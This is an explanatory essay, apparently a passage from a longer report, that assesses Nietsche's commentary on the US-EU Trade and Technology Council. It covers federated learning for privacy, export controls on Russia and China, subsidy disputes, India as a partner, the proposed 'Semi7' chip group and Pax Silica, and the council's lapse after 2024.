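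The EU has slowed down too, with an amendment in force since July 2026 that delays the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary scheme that gives the government early access to the most advanced models, according to Lawfare. This falls short of a single set of risk-based rules for AI applications.

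### Federated learning and the privacy gap

Nietsche expected data privacy to be the main obstacle to cooperation on AI. The EU had insisted on separate talks on personal data transfers because it regarded privacy as a matter of citizens' rights. She wrote that the council would eventually have to discuss privacy anyway, since most critical technologies depend on data.

In the meantime, she suggested federated learning, a way to train one AI model on data held in several places. Suppose that an American hospital has 3,000 scans and a European hospital has 1,000. They could train a shared model as follows:

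1. A central server sends both hospitals the same model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own scans.
3. The hospitals send back the changes to the model's numerical settings, but not the scans.
4. The server averages the changes, usually in proportion to the amount of data. Here the American changes count for three quarters and the European ones for a quarter.
5. The server sends out the improved model, and the process starts again.

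The scans never cross the Atlantic, which removes one large legal problem. But Nietsche went too far when she wrote that the technique would "uphold GDPR", the EU's data protection law. The European hospital still needs a legal basis for using its patients' data, and an attacker can sometimes recover personal details from the changes it sends. Developers can add further protections, but these tend to make the model less accurate or the training more expensive. Nietsche recognised that cost was a problem and proposed a fund to speed up adoption.

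The council took up privacy-enhancing technologies more broadly. These include federated learning, and few organisations had adopted the more advanced ones, according to SIIA's *Recommendations for the Upcoming US-EU Trade & Technology Council*, a paper from a software trade association. In May 2022 the ministers planned a joint project, and in December they decided to assess the technologies' use in health and medicine, as IAPP's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council settle on AI roadmap* reports. The two sides also signed an agreement for their researchers to collaborate on AI for the public good, according to The European Conservative's *EU and U.S. Join Forces in AI Regulatory Efforts*. These steps fit her idea of cooperating despite different privacy laws.

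The separate talks on data transfers also succeeded. In May 2022 Kenneth Propp, a former legal counsellor at the American mission to the EU, wrote in the Atlantic Council's *Russian aggression brings EU and US together on trade and tech* that a new accord was close. The Commission approved it in July 2023 as the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. It gives companies a legal way to send personal data to the United States but does not align the two sides' privacy laws. The EU was probably right to keep these talks apart from the council.

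### Export controls

Nietsche devoted only a few lines of her October commentary to export controls. She welcomed Washington's return to working with allies after what she saw as Trump's overuse of unilateral controls. She wrote that the council's working group should share good practice to strengthen EU member states' systems, and identify technologies to restrict.

The first part addressed a weakness. EU countries have separate export control systems, as Wolf, Kilcrease and Helder (2022) mentioned in comments to the working group, so a technology that is hard to export from one country may be easier to export from another. The second part carries an economic risk. Tight American controls could let Chinese competitors take markets, according to *Time to Rethink Export Controls for Strengthened US-EU Cooperation*, a paper from the Brussels think tank ECIPE. This risk does not rule out controls,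 but it is a reason to choose technologies carefully and to act with other suppliers.

The working group agreed on its programme in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the two sides quickly adopted similar bans on exports to Russia and Belarus. The bans covered goods on the international control lists, other advanced technology with possible military uses (such as electronics and lasers), and sales to military customers. As Wolf and Weinstein observed, this showed that the allies could control goods not on the international lists.

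The council deserves some of the credit. A senior Commission official said it was "easy for us to change track" because officials on both sides already knew each other through the working groups, according to DW's *Trans-Atlantic pushback against Moscow* (2022). Frances Burwell, one of the two regular guests on Nietsche's podcast, wrote for the Atlantic Council that the seventh working group made the rapid response possible because it had already brought the key experts together.

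The ministers called the foundation they had laid through the council "indispensable" to cooperation on the controls. The annex on export controls in the same U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council statement contains a more modest claim, that officials worked out technical details "on the margins" of the group. Russia's invasion supplied the political will, and the group's contacts probably saved time. Agreeing on controls was also easier for Russia than for China, since European governments already wanted to punish Russia.

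In October 2022 the United States imposed sweeping controls on sales of advanced chip technology to China without a joint decision by the council. Nietsche had hoped such unilateral action was over. European governments then had to decide how to respond to the controls, as ECFR's *Caught in the crossfire* describes.

According to Kratz and Seaman, later talks on chip controls also took place outside the council. The most important European decision was up to the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Kratz and Seaman added that American measures, including the subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act, had made it harder for Europeans to adopt similar controls, because this could look like giving in to Washington.

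## What limits did she see, and what became of the council?

In 2022 Nietsche co-wrote a report that found there was no transatlantic technology strategy. By 2023 she thought the council had too few members for its work on semiconductors and neglected the Indo-Pacific. The council's ministers last met in April 2024, and it lapsed under Donald Trump without any known decision to abolish it.

### A forum without a strategy

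Nietsche wrote *Lighting the Path* with six CNAS colleagues. It appeared on 30 August 2022, eleven months after the Pittsburgh meeting, when the council had held two ministerial meetings. The paper argued that the United States and Europe had to compete together against authoritarian governments or lose to them. They needed a strategy for this, but "no such strategy currently exists", according to CNAS (2022). A forum can be useful before its members have a strategy, but the common democratic agenda Nietsche had hoped for in 2021 was clearly still missing.

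The seven authors set the allies two tasks. The first was to manage their rifts, such as those over digital sovereignty, competition policy, China and privacy. The second was to "protect and promote", which meant keeping sensitive technology from rivals while staying ahead in developing it. The council was badly placed to do some of the first task because the governments had moved competition policy and data transfers into separate talks.

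It did better on coverage. The authors named seven fields in which the allies should lead, and by the last ministerial meeting the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council had some work under way in each:

- **AI:** the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute promised to set up a dialogue.
- **Biotechnology:** the two sides looked forward to cooperating on shared research priorities.
- **Clean energy technology:** they planned to exchange details of their subsidies, starting with one industry.
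- **Information and communications technology:** they were supporting secure networks in Costa Rica, Jamaica, Kenya and the Philippines.
- **Quantum technology:** a task force was still discussing how far each side would open its research programmes to the other, and how to handle intellectual property.
- **Semiconductors:** they were sharing information on subsidies and on possible shortages.
- **Standards:** they had helped to bring about common international standards for charging heavy electric vehicles.

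Most of this was still preparation after two and a half years.

### The Inflation Reduction Act

Subsidies soon caused the council's worst quarrel, though CNAS had not listed them among the four rifts. The Inflation Reduction Act, which Biden signed two weeks before *Lighting the Path* came out, tied some of its clean energy subsidies to local content, so a product qualified only if enough of it came from certain places. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules prohibit such conditions, and the United States had never written them into law before, according to Bruegel's *How should Europe react to the Inflation Reduction Act?* (2023).

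The council held its third ministerial meeting during this dispute, on 5 December 2022. Four days later, on the podcast Brussels Sprouts, Nietsche and Andrea Kendall-Taylor asked Tyson Barker and Frances Burwell for their main takeaways from the meeting. Nietsche was a host, and no view of hers on the meeting or the Act is on record. In unsigned notes to the June 2023 episode, CNAS blamed "fissures in transatlantic industrial policy" for the lack of concrete results at the earlier meetings.

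The governments first gave the dispute to a separate task force. In March 2023 Biden and von der Leyen set up a Clean Energy Incentives Dialogue and decided to make it part of the council, according to the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President von der Leyen* (2023). They wanted to stop their subsidies from disrupting transatlantic trade and to share information about the practices of countries such as China. They also opened talks on a critical minerals agreement, which would have let minerals extracted or processed in the EU count towards an American tax credit for clean vehicles.

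These efforts produced little. In April 2024, a year after the dialogue began, the ministers were still only planning to share specific information about their subsidies. The minerals talks were unfinished in November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024). The talks on steel and aluminium were also unfinished, though Biden and von der Leyen had hoped to complete them by October 2023.

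In October 2021, Nietsche warned of a subsidy race over chips. She was right that subsidies would strain the partnership, although the worst trouble came in clean energy.

### India as a bridge

In September 2023 Jorge and Nietsche criticised the council's latest joint statement because it "did not mention the Indo-Pacific partners". They called this "a notable oversight", since technology supply chains run through both regions.

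This is mostly right about the wording of the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's Luleå statement of May 2023. The statement never uses the term "Indo-Pacific" or names India, South Korea or Taiwan, and it refers to Japan only indirectly, as a member of the G7. But the ministers did not leave out the region entirely, because they promised to support a 5G network in the Philippines, along with cybersecurity training and a data centre for satellite observations. Jorge and Nietsche evidently knew of the council's work in developing countries, because they wanted Washington, Brussels and Delhi to coordinate their telecoms aid there.

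The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council also included outsiders when it chose to. Ministers from Jamaica and Kenya joined its December 2022 meeting, but the council treated their countries as recipients of aid, whereas Jorge and Nietsche wanted partners who would help develop technology and set rules.

They thought one reason for the council's reluctance was the disagreement between Americans and Europeans over China. Agence Europe's *EU27 get agreement on softening language on China in joint statement* gives this some support, though it doesn't prove that the disagreement kept India out. It reports that several EU countries asked for softer language before Luleå, and that the Commission persuaded Washington to remove certain references to China. The final text still criticised China's treatment of foreign medical device makers and its amplification of Russian disinformation.

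Jorge and Nietsche proposed India as the bridge to the region because both sides already had close ties with it. The EU had set up a second Trade and Technology Council with Delhi. The United States worked with India in the Quad and in a bilateral initiative on critical and emerging technology. They suggested cooperation in several areas:

- **Chip packaging**, the step of putting chips in protective cases. China dominated this work, and the American company Micron had recently committed money to a packaging plant in India.
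- **Quantum research**, through a mechanism linking the two EU councils.
- **Standards**, by connecting the Quad's standards network with the US–EU system for exchanging information.
- **6G**, with early agreement on security risks and joint work on standards.

They acknowledged that India had long been the largest buyer of Russian arms, that its democracy had weakened under Narendra Modi, and that it had shut down the internet 84 times in 2022, more than any other country. These problems make "ideal bridge" a generous description. It is also unclear why the Americans and Europeans needed a bridge to Japan, which already belonged to the G7 with them and was a much more established chip producer than India.

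The US–EU council held its last meeting about six months after Jorge and Nietsche's article appeared, which left little time to link it with the EU–India council. The EU–India council has lasted longer. It met for the third time in July 2026, when the two sides agreed to finish upgrading it by the end of the year, according to *India-EU Strengthen Ties on AI, Semiconductors, Clean Tech* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI. They also agreed to open formal negotiations on India's association with Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme.

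### From a subsidy race to the "Semi7"

The council responded to the danger of a chip subsidy race with transparency. At Luleå the ministers announced that the two sides had begun formally sharing information about their public support for chipmakers. They also set up a way to consult each other when a subsidy race threatened. Officials also compared subsidy terms, such as whether a government could reclaim part of a company's excessive profits, but none of these measures limited how much either side could spend.

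A second mechanism was meant to warn of shortages early. According to IEU Monitoring (2024), the two sides activated it after China announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. The ministers later wrote that it had proved useful for monitoring both markets. But monitoring could not replace Chinese supplies, and the council did not include Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, where much of the chip industry is.

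In her September 2023 article in The Diplomat, Nietsche described American chip diplomacy as a "Goldilocks problem". The existing small groups, including the council and the Quad, had too few countries to see the whole supply chain, while large organisations had too many members with different goals to reach consensus. Her examples of large organisations were the WTO and the OSCE, though the OSCE is a European security organisation and she may have meant the OECD.

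Her solution was a "Semi7" of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, with the EU as an observer. It would have three aims:

1. **Assess risks together.** The members would first map the supply chain and find the points that a crisis over Taiwan would threaten. Nietsche cited the council's subsidy mechanism as a precedent for the openness this required.
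2. **Take joint defensive action**, such as export controls or limits on investment. She argued that controls work only if every country producing the technology takes part, since otherwise the buyer goes elsewhere and American companies lose sales.
3. **Make supply more resilient.** The members would coordinate their investments to avoid duplication. They could also pay for chip design, assembly or testing in cheaper countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia.

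By this point she was more concerned with coordinating subsidies than with preventing them. This was realistic, because governments in America, Europe and Asia were already spending heavily.

Nietsche expected critics to object that the seven partners disagreed about China, especially about how dangerous its chip industry was. She replied that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait was the greater concern. The CIA's director, William Burns, had cited intelligence that Xi Jinping wanted the Chinese army to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027. China could also pressure TSMC, Taiwan's main chipmaker, without invading. Nietsche wrote that all the partners "barring Taiwan" worried about relying on the island and wanted to diversify, whatever they thought of Chinese chips.

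The reply works fairly well for the first and third aims, because countries can map a supply chain and back new factories without agreeing on how to treat China. The reply does not work for the second aim, because the controls she had in mind would mainly affect China. Nietsche admitted that joint defensive action was "by far the most complicated task". The US and Dutch governments could both fear losing Taiwanese chips and still disagree about which machines Dutch companies should stop selling to Chinese factories. In April 2024 Washington was still urging the EU and ASML to align with its restrictions, according to Digital Watch's *US and EU renew cooperation over concerns about China’s legacy chip production* (2024).

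The larger difficulty is that Nietsche wanted Taiwan to join a group meant to make its other members less dependent on Taiwan. Closer ties with six friendly governments might have justified joining for Taiwan, but she did not argue that they would.

In December 2025 the United States launched a similar group, Pax Silica, to secure supply chains for chips and AI. Its partners include Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Netherlands, United Kingdom, Israel*. India joined in February 2026, as DIGITIMES's *India joins US-led Pax Silica, deepening tech and semiconductor alignment* (2026) reports. Germany, the Netherlands and the EU were among nine new signatories in June, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). Taiwan takes part but has not signed.

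All seven of Nietsche's countries are therefore involved. The members committed to reducing excessive dependencies, including on China, so their differences over China did not stop them from forming a group. The EU is a full signatory, not an observer. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signing as a way to improve coordination among trusted partners.

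But Pax Silica does not show that the Semi7 would have worked. It has more than twice as many participants as she proposed, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes it as a non-binding declaration that introduces no new chip policies. Agreement came easily partly because the declaration required so little. Even so, The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* reports that European critics feared signing would tie Europe to American AI technology and export controls, and that France had called the pact colonisation.

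### The last two meetings

The council's fifth ministerial meeting, in Washington on 30 January 2024, was the only one without a joint statement. The two sides issued separate accounts. Both feared that Chinese subsidies would create a glut of "legacy" chips, the older types used in many ordinary products, so they also met industry representatives to discuss them.

The sixth meeting, in Leuven in April, produced more on paper. The ministers planned to extend both chip mechanisms for three years. They promised to consult each other before acting on legacy chips and left open the possibility of joint measures. They also published a catalogue of good practice in green public purchasing and announced a shared collection of resources for officials who screen foreign investments.

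Antony Blinken had called the Leuven meeting the "capstone TTC", according to the Congressional Research Service. The ministers, however, wrote that it was important to keep a working forum, and they planned to spend the rest of 2024 asking businesses, unions and others about its future. American and European elections were due that year, so they could not promise much more.

### Was it worth having?

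Europeans generally rated the council more highly than Americans did, according to *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), a paper from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM. PISM considered the council's successes limited but thought it had significantly improved the exchange of information. The Heritage Foundation, a think tank close to Trump, questioned whether the council had any point. Some Democrats also found it inefficient, and PISM wrote that a review would have been likely even if Kamala Harris had won the presidency.

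The council did worst on trade. The EU had first conceived it as a way to promote trade and improve access to the American market, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Adaptation or Atrophy?*, but PISM found that the council rarely worked on trade issues. Bernd Lange, who chaired the European Parliament's trade committee, judged it by a much lower standard because he remembered the standstill of Trump's first term. Table.Media's *Review of the EU-US TTC* quotes him as saying that the most important thing about the council was "that it exists at all".

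Lange's standard is too low for a body that occupied five senior politicians and ten working groups. But the contacts mattered when Russia invaded Ukraine, and neither side could have known in 2021 that it would need them so soon. On balance, the council was probably useful for sharing information but poor at settling disputes.

The council's informality also made it fragile. The Congressional Research Service had asked whether results that Congress never enacted would last. The next president could drop the council without a vote or stop sending ministers to it.

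### After Trump's return

In March 2025, PISM expected American officials to ignore the council's meetings until it ceased to operate in practice. The council had already missed at least one scheduled meeting. Formally ending it would have required one side to take official steps, and PISM doubted that the new administration would bother with a body so little known to the public. No seventh ministerial meeting has followed.

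Trade talks moved outside the council. The US and EU struck a deal at Turnberry in Scotland in July 2025 and issued a joint statement in August. The European Parliament approved the deal by 440 votes to 151 in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*). EU governments adopted the tariff cuts the deal required the same month, according to the Council of the EU.

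The deal did not settle the argument over European digital rules. Washington objects most to the Digital Markets Act and to the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, hinted that lower steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on the EU relaxing its digital rules, according to an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*. The EU saw this as a violation of the Turnberry truce.

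The warning in *Lighting the Path* about rifts has held up well, especially on competition policy and digital sovereignty. In June 2026 the Commission proposed measures to build more chips and AI infrastructure in Europe. Privacy has been less of a problem since the 2023 agreement on data transfers, but talks on police access to electronic evidence froze in 2026, according to DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), which draws on workshops with officials and experts. The participants saw no deliberate decision by either side to separate on digital issues, and many were pursuing small bilateral agreements.

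The seven authors did not foresee the most damaging event, the White House's failed attempt to annex Greenland early in 2026. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, attributes the collapse of trust to that attempt rather than to any quarrel about technology. Scott, who ran the DFRLab workshops, sees the two sides moving closer on child safety online and on competition cases against Google. But he calls cooperation on these issues a "non-starter" for now, because neither government can publicly admit how much they agree on.

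US and EU officials still talk. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, joined EU trade ministers by video on 30 November 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026). Earlier that month, Blockmans (2026), in *Tech tightrope. Elements for a positive transatlantic agenda*, called for cooperation on AI safety, chip supply chains, cybersecurity and research without adopting identical regulation. Nietsche had asked for something similar from the Trade and Technology Council five years earlier, after its Pittsburgh meeting.
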